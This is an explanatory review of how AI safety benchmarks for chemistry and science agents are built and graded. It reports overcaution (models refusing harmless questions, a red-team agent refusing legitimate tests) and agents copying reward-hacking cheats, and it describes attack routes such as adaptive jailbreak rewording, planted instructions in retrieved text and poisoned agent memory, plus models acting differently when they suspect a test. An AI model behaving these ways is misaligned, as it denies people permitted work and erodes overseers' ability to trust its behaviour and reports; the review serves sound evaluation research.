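*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests. When asked directly, with three tries per request, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna each to 4%, and GPT-5.6-Luna to 10%. All four rates are below GPT-5's 12.2% for chemistry on *SoSBench*, which allowed only one try.

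This may be progress, but the requests and the judges both differ. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the scorers from all five. The safest and least safe models kept their rankings across these combinations, but the rankings of models with additional training varied considerably.

### The same model inside an agent

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model still refuses harmful requests when it runs inside a scientific agent. They took 50 requests from SafeSciBench, an existing collection, each asking for a chemical change that would make a compound more harmful. They sent the requests to each GPT model alone and then to the same model inside five published agents for chemistry and biomedicine, so only the surrounding software (the "harness") changed. GPT-5.5, one of the four models tested, filled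 all three judging roles.

Direct requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded 2% of the time without a harness, 2% inside the agent STELLA, 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. The success rate for GPT-6-Luna hardly changed across these five settings.

Comparing the most successful attack method in each case, GPT-5.5 was about twice as vulnerable inside the agents (52% to 60% of requests) as it was alone (26%). The gap was much larger for an adaptive attack, in which a model rewrites each request after reading the target's replies. This attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% inside the agents. That gap overstates the effect of the agents, because two simple fixed rewordings had already worked on GPT-5.5 alone for 20% and 26% of requests. The 2% therefore mostly shows that the adaptive attack suited the bare model badly. For GPT-6-Luna,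 the most successful methods worked on 16% of requests alone and 18% to 30% inside the agents. This difference is modest, given that each request is worth two percentage points and the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once.

The experiment doesn't support blaming the agents' external tools. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, switching off STELLA's tools lowered the adaptive attack's success rate only from 54% to 52%, and switching off Biomni's raised it from 56% to 60%. The cause may be the harness's instructions or the repeated calls to the model. Whatever the cause, a laboratory can't assume that a model's published safety score applies to the agent it has built around that model.

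No chemist checked whether the harmful answers would work. DrugAgent running on GPT-5.2 scored 28% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 62%, so some of DrugAgent's compliant answers probably contained poor chemistry.

### Attacks that arrive through tools and memory

Lee and colleagues delivered every attack as a message from the user, but an attacker can also plant text in an agent's documents, tool results or saved notes. Yao, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around these routes, *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, for agents in chemistry and materials science.

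It has 432 fixed cases and almost no fixed prompts. Each case specifies a class of hazard, a scenario, a set of tools and a route for the attack:

8 hazard classes × 3 scenarios × 18 valid pairings of tools and route = 432

One route is a direct request. The other five are misleading follow-up messages, a chain of tool calls that look harmless one by one, slanted tool results, an instruction planted in retrieved text, and a false entry in the agent's memory. A pairing is valid only if the tools make the route possible, so the memory attack appears only where the agent has a memory. For every route except the direct request, a model playing four roles writes the wording during the test. It plans the attack, writes each message, checks that the attack used its assigned route, and judges progress.

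These cases specify the grading rule and the target outcome but leave the prompt open, whereas the Argonne design would produce prompts that still lack a grading rule. If a builder can specify only part of an item in advance, the rule and outcome seem the better part to specify, because a prompt's wording goes out of date faster than the definition of a dangerous result.

A separate adjudicator grades the final output on four levels, from refusal to a complete procedure, and only a complete procedure counts as a success. Yao and colleagues do not name the model used as the adjudicator or compare its verdicts with chemists' judgments. The benchmark's workflow is simulated, so a success does not mean that the procedure would work in a laboratory.

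Attacks succeeded in 442 of 1,728 runs (25.6%). The rates were 36.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 35.9% for GPT-5.1, 21.1% for Qwen3.5 and 8.6% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Average success rates ranged from 18.4% to 26.5% across four attacker models and from 9.8% to 35.0% across the four targets. The results thus depended more on the target than on the attacker, which is desirable in a test of targets.

Direct requests succeeded in 28.9% of runs, slightly more than the 24.6% for the five adaptive routes combined. The adaptive attacks are still worth testing because those delivered through retrieved text or memory put the user at risk. The user has made a legitimate request and may receive a hazardous procedure without wanting one. Poisoned memory had the highest success rate, at 35.4%, but was tested in only 96 runs.

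Checking proposed substances against a registry of known hazards cut the overall attack success rate from 25.6% to 9.2%. The best general defence against prompt injection, a filter on the tools an agent may use, was less effective, reducing the rate from 24.6% to 15.0% on the two routes where it applied.

The researchers then tried the cases on five existing agent set-ups, along with a harmless version of every task. An agent's ASR is hard to interpret without its completion rate on the harmless versions. ChemGraph, a multi-role system, released a complete hazardous procedure in only 1.5% of cases, but it mostly failed to finish tasks of either kind, completing only 4.9% of the harmless ones. SKY, a materials agent, completed 45.4% of the harmful tasks and 71.2% of the harmless ones. It did recognise some hazards, refusing 51 of the 240 harmful tasks but only one harmless task.

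The group publishes the case categories, the overall verdicts and hashes, short digital fingerprints that can later show whether a private record has changed. It withholds the identities of the hazards, the attack text and the agents' outputs. *SoSBench*, by contrast, offers its full set of prompts to verified researchers who log in. The group's stricter policy gives a would-be poisoner much less useful information, but it also prevents other scientists from rerunning the same attacks or checking the adjudicator's decisions.

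### Unsafe settings on simulated instruments

*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produced SciSafetyBench, which *SciTrace* later reused, and an agent meant to do well on it. GPT-4.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the literature and drafted the benchmark's 240 research tasks, ten for each combination of six fields and four types of risk. People checked the sources, and experts filtered and revised the tasks. GPT-4o wrote another 120 cases about operating 30 scientific instruments, and experts reviewed those cases too.

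GPT-4o graded the agents' written work for safety on a scale from 0.5 to 5. In a small human check, three educated annotators rated ten ideas each, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.80.

On 20 biology tasks, two existing AI-scientist systems both scored 2.45 for safety. SafeScientist scored 3.30 without its filter on incoming requests and 4.83 with it. But the filter rejected 18 of the 20 tasks, and the researchers scored every rejection as a 5. The other two tasks must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the filter, so the improvement came entirely from refusals. Refusing this often isn't obviously good, because in half of the benchmark's risk types the danger comes from side effects or the work itself, not from a malicious user.

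The instrument cases are more informative because a program can grade them. Each simulated instrument is a function with limits on settings such as pressure or speed, and a call that violates a limit is unsafe. With an honest user, the agent's calls were safe 43.3% of the time. This fell to 5.8% when a malicious instructor joined the experiment. Adding a monitor that watched the calls raised it to 47.5%.

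### What people still had to do

All of these projects automated the writing of text more fully than the decision about what counts as harm.

| Project | Who or what wrote the items | What people did | Who or what graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (*SoSBench*) | GPT-4o-mini, starting from templates | Chose hazard terms, wrote some templates, inspected the final set | Llama Guard 3 during construction, GPT-5 afterwards |
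| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (SciSafetyBench) | Four commercial models | Checked sources, filtered and revised tasks | GPT-4o for text, fixed limits for instruments |
| Li and colleagues (*SciHazard*) | Several frontier models | Settled disputed severity labels, graded a sample of answers | Models with checklists and web searches |
| Yao and colleagues (*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*) | Fixed combinations, with wording from an attacker agent | Designed the categories and attack routes | An unnamed adjudicator |
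| Lee and colleagues | An existing collection, with rewording by an adaptive attack | Designed the comparison | GPT-5.5 in three roles |

None of the five is a multi-agent generator like the one Argonne proposes. In *SoSBench*, each model does one fixed job whenever the program calls it. No orchestrator assigns the work, and GPT-4o-mini gets no information about why a prompt failed. The *SafeScientist* paper tests its cooperating agents rather than using them to write the tests. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* comes closest, since its planner, attacker and checkers resemble the Argonne roles, but they write conversations during a test instead of building a set of test items beforehand.

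Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report how many model-written drafts their experts rejected, so readers can't work out from these papers how much expert time one usable item takes.

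## Does dividing the work among several agents help?

No published study appears to have compared a team of agents with a single model at writing security tests with the same budget. Evidence from related tasks suggests that a separate checker can be useful, but that dividing a job among copies of one model often gains little.

### The case for separate roles

Besides the conflict of aims, Chaturvedi and colleagues expect a single model to write poor science benchmarks because it lacks deep knowledge of the field and is less inventive than a varied team of human attackers. They think its prompts would be generic or scientifically implausible, and therefore easy for a target model to resist.

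The best argument for separate agents is that making a prompt look innocent conflicts with scoring it accurately. If a model does both in one long conversation, its justifications for the prompt are still in its context and can influence the score. A refiner that starts a new conversation avoids this because it receives only the prompt.

The other two reasons depend on which models, documents and tools the agents use. Telling a model that it is a chemist doesn't teach it any chemistry. If the domain agent and the quality-control agent are the same model with different instructions, and that model is wrong about a compound, the error will probably get past both. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same errors. Separate roles could add knowledge or variety if the agents used different models,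 documents or tools, but the Argonne paper doesn't specify whether they did.

### Comparisons with a single agent

Teams usually make more model calls than a single agent, so they may do better only because they use more computation. According to the website Tandemly, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford controlled for this by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens. On two sets of multi-step reasoning questions, a single agent matched or beat every team, except at very small budgets.

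*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares six team set-ups with a single agent on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use, with GPT-4.1 in every role. Its first version reports that at most one of the six beat the matched single agent. But writing test items is a different job from answering questions, and open-ended writing may benefit more from a second reader.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) splits each task among a planner, an executor and a verifier, and uses access controls to ensure that no single role can read the full requirements, edit the work and also certify the result. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses these runs for six models and 28 tasks. Removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 percentage points, and removing the verifier lowered it by 11 to 12. The full team passed 36.0% of the time, compared with 31.1% for a single agent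 with all the information, but this difference could be due to chance. A lower pass rate after removing a role can show that a team depends on that role, but it doesn't establish that the team is better than one agent.

The original grading had shown a much larger gap, 35.4% against 15.9%. Most of that gap arose because single agents often omitted the sign-off that the grader expected from a verifier.

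### What benchmark builders have tested

The most impressive result for a multi-agent pipeline comes from software engineering. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) built programming benchmarks from written specifications and checked every item against its source, the specification and its expected outcome. Of the pipeline's 198 items, 180 met all the criteria, compared with 10 of the 200 that Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, produced from the same specifications. Finding and building each pipeline item took 36 minutes and cost $0.79 on average.

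That gap is too large to dismiss, but the pipeline had other features besides the extra agents. Before the search began, one model turned the specification into explicit selection rules and another reviewed them. Ordinary software then reran each item in a fresh environment, which exposed items that worked only on the machine where an agent had built them. A single agent could use the same rules and reruns, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the separate roles contributed.

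*BenchAgents* (Butt, Chandrasekaran et al., 2024) divided the work among four agents, all running on GPT-4o. One planned the benchmark, one wrote the items, one checked them, and one prepared the grading. Developers reviewed the plans and code. This process produced 2,000 calendar-scheduling problems and 2,000 writing tasks with many constraints.

The checker passed at least 93% of the calendar problems on each of four criteria, but only 73% of the writing tasks on feasibility, partly because the writing agent had set contradictory constraints. So the checker did catch some mistakes by a writer that shared its base model. Human raters then assessed 50 unfiltered items from each set, and the checker agreed with them 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the criterion. Some of that agreement is weak evidence that the checker works. It passed 99% of calendar problems for clarity and agreed with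 the raters on 96%, so approving everything would have done about as well.

The main experiments in the 2024 version do not include a run with a single model or a run with a role removed. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that their method costs more than single calls to a model. They leave to future work whether using different models for different agents would help.

Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent vs. Agent*, automated a step that the Argonne design omits. Their generator, AgentHarm-Gen, takes a description of an agent's tools and writes harmful tasks and a grading function for each. They tested it with 174 tools for email, payments, shopping and similar services. Each grading function checks whether the target called the required tools in the right order, then asks a judge model whether the task succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote both the tasks and the grading functions, so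 the same misunderstanding of a tool could appear in both. The researchers list validating the grading functions as future work.

The 71 finished tasks were fairly complex, requiring an average of 5.75 tool calls, compared with 3.70 in AgentHarm, the benchmark they extend. But they were poor attacks as first written, and the five target models refused 94% to 98% of them. The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each task up to twice, based on the target's reply and the grading result. The average harm score against GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.02 to 0.45. Against o4-mini and two Gemini models, it reached only 0.13 or 0.14.

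Using a separate refiner may explain some of this improvement. However, the comparison is between one attempt and the best of three, and the paper doesn't report how well Claude does when it rewrites its own tasks using the same feedback. DeepSeek-R1 was also given the grading criteria that an attempt had missed, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring the tasks to the grader.

Kulkarni and colleagues varied the number of attempts and the attacking model, but not the number of roles. On 44 AgentHarm tasks, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with a smaller Qwen model as the attacker lowered the score against GPT-4o from 0.83 to 0.60, so the choice of model matters. The paper's main text gives no costs.

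In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu and colleagues came closer to a direct test by examining what five of their seven agents contributed. They measured the size of the resulting benchmark and the gap between the highest and lowest model scores, neither of which measures the quality of the items. Removing a deduplication agent will almost inevitably make a benchmark larger, and flawed items can widen the gap between models as well as sound ones can. They also found that agents were much more likely to succeed with purpose-built tools, which keep an agent to a fixed routine. Ordinary software may also account for much of the improvement in *BenchMeUp*.

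### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

A team can also do worse than one agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit, but no program could meet both. Either a single agent did the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

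With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a builder can't predict the size of the gap from a model's ability.

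Another Claude model read the sepsis transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker for the recommender. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to give every agent a written safety specification and make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file.

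These were software teams running only on Claude models, so any lesson for benchmark writing is an inference. In the Argonne design, each agent handles one stage, and none is responsible for making sure the finished set tests what the user asked for. The quality-control agent is the natural choice for that job. It would need a written specification, complete items it can run from prompt to grade, and authority to reject anything, including the domain agent's concepts. Adding more reviewers with narrow duties would probably help less.

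### When agents copy what passed

Even a reliable checker may not stop the writers from cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

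One experiment added a reviewer running on GPT-5.6-Luna, the same model as the workers. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that a model in a separate role can recognise misconduct by other copies of itself. But the cheats broke an explicit rule and were visible in the code. A false assumption about chemistry is harder to catch, because the reviewer may make the same one.

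The reviewer's verdicts did not stop the cheating from spreading. Of the 172 workers that saw the cheat in the team's record, 59 (34%) also cheated, even though the cheat was almost always marked as rejected. Models differed greatly. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

In a benchmark generator, the equivalent of a cheat would be a draft that scores well without testing anything, such as a request that lost its harmful part during revision. If an adversary agent sees that the refiner accepted one, it may well write more. This is again an inference, since all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems. It suggests keeping the writers from seeing one another's drafts, including rejected ones, although Vaid has not tested whether hiding rejected work stops the copying. He recommends accepting code only after it passes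 hidden tests, and a quality-control agent could similarly apply a check that the writers never see.

Starting a new conversation for each concept might help too. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents with no earlier cheat to copy.

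### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would need four set-ups, so that researchers could separate the effect of dividing roles from the effect of mixing models.

| | One base model | Several base models |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does every job | One model writes, refines and checks all the items | Each model does the whole job alone, and the researchers pool the items |
| Separate agents | Copies of one model fill the five Argonne roles | Different models fill the five roles |

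Without the pooled set-up, a win for the mixed team might be due entirely to the variety of models.

All four set-ups would receive the same seed goals, list of hazards, documents and tools, and the same dollar budget, which would also cover rejected drafts and attacks on development models. Each would produce complete items, with grading rules, in a common format so that scientists could rate them without knowing which set-up wrote them. The scientists would judge whether the science is right, whether the prompt still pursues its seed goal, and whether the grading rule would identify a harmful answer.

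The main result should be how many usable items a team and a single model each produce on the same budget. Suppose the single model writes 300 items, of which 60% are usable, while the team writes 200, of which 75% are usable. The team has the better rate, but the single model produces more usable items, 180 to 150. Researchers should also count how many seed goals have at least one usable item, since 180 variations on a few ideas would make a poor benchmark.

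The scientists would need to rate about 150 items from each set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75%. For four set-ups, that is 600 items, or 100 hours of expert time at ten minutes per item. The total would be higher in practice, because each set-up needs several independent runs in case one bad plan spoils every item in a run.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes AutoBenchmark, a system in which a single research agent builds a benchmark and revises it after other models attempt the tasks. To check whether the agent is gaming this feedback, the researchers also test additional models whose results it never receives. A security version of this safeguard would test the finished items on target models that played no part in building them.

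If separate roles did perform better, a follow-up could remove one role at a time and give its share of the budget to the remaining agents. That would show which of the five roles improve the results more than the other agents would with the same share.

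## Are the generated items scientifically sound and harmful if answered?

To count as usable, a generated item should at least make scientific sense, and a model that complies with it should be doing something harmful.

### What makes an item valid

Psychologists developed the idea of validity for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A test is valid to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. The quiz helper with the secret answer "copper" shows how a security benchmark can lack validity.

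Face validity is whether an item looks right to someone who knows the subject. The teacher would throw out a prompt that asks about a physics quiz, because the secret is about chemistry. Content validity is whether the whole set of items covers the domain. A set of fifty direct questions would lack content validity, because it would miss attacks in which pupils plant instructions in a worksheet.

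The attacks a benchmark counts as successful also need to correspond to real harm, which psychologists would discuss under predictive or ecological validity. Suppose one item asks which metal electricians use for household wiring. If the model being tested replies "copper", the grading rule records a successful attack, even though the answer reveals nothing harmful.

Benchmark builders often neglect these questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published through 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

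A review of benchmark papers found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with harmlessness as one example. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. At least 27% took some items from whatever data was at hand. Language models had written items for 31.2% of the benchmarks, and the reviewers advise checking every item in such sets.

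These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reread 46 of the papers, the two readers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also ends too early to include any of the science pipelines from 2025 and 2026.

### "Harmful" prompts that break no rule

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, ten written for each of 16 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the tested models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts, and with as many as 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were not harmful. The adult-content category, for instance, included a request for tips on using dating apps.

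Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time, which banned campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would not break it for two. Many of the prompts asked only whether the model could do something, without naming a candidate or a cause. When one prompt asked for persuasive telephone scripts, Llama 3 supplied a bland template.

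The only prompt that clearly violated the policy was about targeting undecided voters, and Llama 3 refused it. Yet the original study reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest of any category. The audit is small and reflects one team's reading of one policy, but even a lenient reader would find it hard to call all ten prompts harmful.

A little algebra shows what such items do to the attack success rate (ASR):

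ASR = v × h + (1 − v) × b

Here v is the share of items that are really harmful, h is the share of those the target complies with, and b is the share of the harmless ones it complies with. Suppose 60 of 100 items are harmful. Model A complies with 5% of the harmful items and 95% of the harmless ones, so its ASR is 3 + 38 = 41%. Model B complies with 20% of the harmful items and 50% of the harmless ones, so its ASR is 12 + 20 = 32%. Model B appears safer, although it is four times as likely to comply with a harmful item.

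An automated pipeline could easily collect harmless items, because almost any development model will answer a draft that lost its harmful part during revision, and the pipeline will count that answer as a successful attack.

### Why science makes this harder

Scientific items can be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice, whereas anyone can see that advice about dating apps is not dangerous. A generator can combine real technical terms into an unanswerable question, such as how to store a compound under conditions where it cannot exist. A model that answers will produce nonsense, which a judge without the relevant knowledge may grade as dangerous. The opposite mistake is to discard a request that looks like routine laboratory work but whose answer would give an attacker a missing step.

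Pipelines that combine lists are especially likely to produce nonsense. The substances, misuse stages and technical obstacles in Li and colleagues' *SciHazard* can be combined in 18,576 ways, and a given obstacle may not make sense at every stage. Experts checked the substances and obstacles, and human annotators then inspected all 3,000 finished questions, including the harmless ones.

Some labeling mistakes still got through the inspection. Among the paper's examples, one harmless question lists a standard technique for identifying chemicals as its "hazardous element". One hazardous question is labeled as being about acquiring materials, although it asks about a much later stage. Wrong labels do less damage than wrong questions, but they suggest that the inspection was not very strict.

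Items can also be too extreme to be useful, because a model's response to a request for a catastrophe that nobody could bring about shows little about how it handles ordinary misuse. Li and colleagues rate 76% of the tasks in SciSafetyBench at the highest of five severity levels, and they consider these mostly infeasible in practice. The exact figure deserves some caution because they designed the scale and were comparing a rival benchmark with their own.

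### What a builder can check items against

| Source | What it can confirm | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations and control lists | Authorities consider the substance or organism dangerous | Whether the request about it makes sense |
| Incident reports | Someone has caused this kind of harm before | Harms that are new or that nobody reported |
| Scientific databases | Names, properties and published results | Whether an answer would help an attacker |
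| Expert panels | Whether the whole item is sound, and what a good answer would be worth to an attacker | Cases where the experts disagree |

Regulations are the best starting point for choosing subjects, as in *SoSBench*, and checking items against databases can then catch factual errors with little effort. Neither source can show that complying with a particular request would be harmful, so experts have to judge that.

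*SciHazard* provides the most relevant evidence on expert ratings of machine-written safety items. Models voted on each question's severity using fixed rules about the legal status of the substance and the apparent intent of the request. When experts applied the same rules to 360 questions, they chose the same severity level as the models 91% of the time and were never more than one level away. This agreement is good evidence that models can apply clear rules, but much weaker evidence that the questions are sound, because the rules don't cover whether the request is scientifically possible.

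Li and colleagues also had doctoral students rate answers to 173 high-risk questions, with three specialists rating each answer. The raters agreed moderately on a single score for overall harm (0.568 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much more on whether someone could carry out the instructions (0.811) and on how much the answer added to what is easy to find (0.768).

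A score combining those two ratings with the question's severity reached 0.832. Part of that improvement is probably automatic, because all three experts' combined scores would include the same severity label. Even so, the separate ratings support asking reviewers of draft items "Would a full answer work?" and "Would it tell an attacker anything hard to find?" instead of the vaguer "Is this harmful?"

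Each answer took 1.47 hours to rate and 0.62 hours to review in each of two rounds, or about 2.7 hours in total. At that rate, 3,000 items would take about 8,100 hours, more than four years of full-time work. Checking only the question should be much quicker, since these experts also had to check facts and write out the plan that the answer implied.

No study appears to have asked specialists to rate both machine-written and human-written attack prompts for soundness and harm without knowing which were which. For a single benchmark, a builder could get a rough but useful estimate of the share of acceptable items by having specialists rate a random sample of 100. If they accepted 80, the true share would probably be between 71% and 87%.

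### Subjects that generators refuse to write about

Generators may refuse to write some of the most important items, which experts then cannot check. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that turns goals written in plain language into attacks. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the paper about the agent, said that it sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model treats the operator's intent as harmful. Strict models refuse most often on subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

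To avoid these refusals, the team used Kimi 2.5, a less restrictive model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge. The team had not finished its full evaluations of those weapons and of child safety when the article appeared in May 2026. The article does not report how often models refused.

A benchmark may have the fewest items on the hazards that could do the most harm, and its total item count would not reveal this. A set of 1,000 prompts might have 300 about research fraud and two about pathogens. For each hazard, builders should publish how many items they requested, how many the generator refused and how many passed review. Experts working under restricted access could write the missing items.

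Instead of refusing, a cautious generator might write a much milder item than the one requested. Unlike a refusal, this would leave no gap in the item count, so only a comparison with the seed goal would reveal it.

### A model that refuses everything

If a benchmark contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect ASR of 0%, even though it would be useless to a hospital that asks how to treat a poisoned patient. *SoSBench* has this weakness, and the Argonne design would have it too, because its orders include no harmless items.

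Li and colleagues wrote their 600 harmless questions by keeping the alarming terms from hazardous questions and changing the purpose to defence, detection or emergency response. The table gives results for six of the models they tested. Newer versions have since replaced all six.

| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | 65.4 |
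| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 8.8% | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 22.8% | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | −7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% | −20.3 |

A model that refused everything would have a difference of 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 look almost equally safe on the hazardous questions alone, but Opus refused more than six times as many harmless questions.

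Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused harmless questions more often than hazardous ones. It may have reacted to the alarming terms themselves. The harmless set may also contain more questions from the fields that companies filter most strictly. Pairing each hazardous item with a harmless twin and comparing refusals within pairs would help separate these explanations. Yao and colleagues similarly wrote a harmless version of every agent task.

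Refusal rates also don't measure how harmful a model's answers are. GPT-5.4 refused few hazardous questions, but its answers were the least harmful of the 19 general models', averaging 1.78 out of 5. Answers from o3 averaged 3.37, the second-highest. The two averages cover different questions, because o3 answered only about 18% of the set, but the gap is large. An item that is "harmful if answered" can still get a harmless answer, so grading has to be based on the content of the reply.

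### When the model suspects a test

A sound, harmful item can still give a misleading result if the target model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied open models that write out their reasoning before answering. On existing collections of harmful requests, the models identified the prompt as a test in their written reasoning in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the collection.

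*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found signs of suspicion in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where the model received continuing feedback. Most came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The reasoning summaries from Claude Fable 5.2 contained none.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, however. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a tool at Anthropic that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. This text showed signs of unspoken suspicion more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the inputs to be more realistic. The text sometimes includes false details, and nobody can check it directly against what the model "believes".

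Models seem to recognize many tests by their format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell test transcripts from real ones, and 24 did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.819 for people. The best score was only 0.622 on a separate set of prompts, in which both the tests and the real use included benchmark-style and casual wording.

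*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified current safety tests as tests. Automatically generated items may be even easier to recognise as tests if they share a template or writing style. No study appears to have compared how recognisable machine-written and human-written science items are.

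Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the *SayDo* episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But the scenes that looked most staged may also have been the most obviously dangerous, which could explain the difference. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a simulated test but still carried out the operator's instruction.

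*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments with mixed results. In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026, Aranguri and Bloom found that stating a suspicion that it was being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, a public-safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only a limited effect in open reasoning models.

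Feng and colleagues' results are closer to the second view. When they suppressed the neurons in one model that were most associated with statements about being tested, the model refused less often. The loss of those statements explained only 4% to 10% of that change, because the same neurons also contribute to refusals.

The bias can also run the other way. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may comply more readily when real consequences seem absent. Nayan and colleagues found that calling a harmful request hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Telling 35 models that a grader would assess the reply lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling them the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%. Models may simply become more careful whenever a prompt emphasises that the reply matters.

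A builder therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed amount to every ASR. It would be more useful to report how often models state suspicion of each item. The builder could then rewrite the items that most often raise suspicion, adding details found in real laboratory requests, such as earlier results or a half-finished analysis. Specialists would need to check the rewritten items again, because added detail can introduce new scientific errors.

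## Can the grading model be trusted?

Even a sound item gives a wrong score if the judge misclassifies the reply. In most pipelines the judge is a language model. It receives the seed goal, the target model's reply and grading instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. If it returns a score, the builder also has to choose the cut-off above which an attack counts as a success. Some judges are general chatbots with a grading prompt, and others are models trained only to label text as harmful or harmless.

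Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge reports as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it reports as successes. In the quiz example, 17 of the 50 replies gave the answer away, 12 by naming copper and five by hinting at it. The search for the word "copper" found only the 12 that named it, so its TPR was 12/17, or 71%. It flagged none of the 33 safe replies, so its FPR was 0.

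### How the judge's mistakes change the score

Call the true success rate a. The judge reports a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the failures, which make up the remaining 1 − a. Adding the two gives the attack success rate (ASR) that a benchmark will report on average:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show that a single judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. Suppose the true attack success rate is 50% for both. On the first model's replies, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, so the measured success rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. On the second model's replies, the rates are 0.76 and 0.16, so the measured success rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 46%. The judge classifies 80% of the replies correctly in both cases, so its accuracy alone would not reveal that the 14-point gap comes from its errors.

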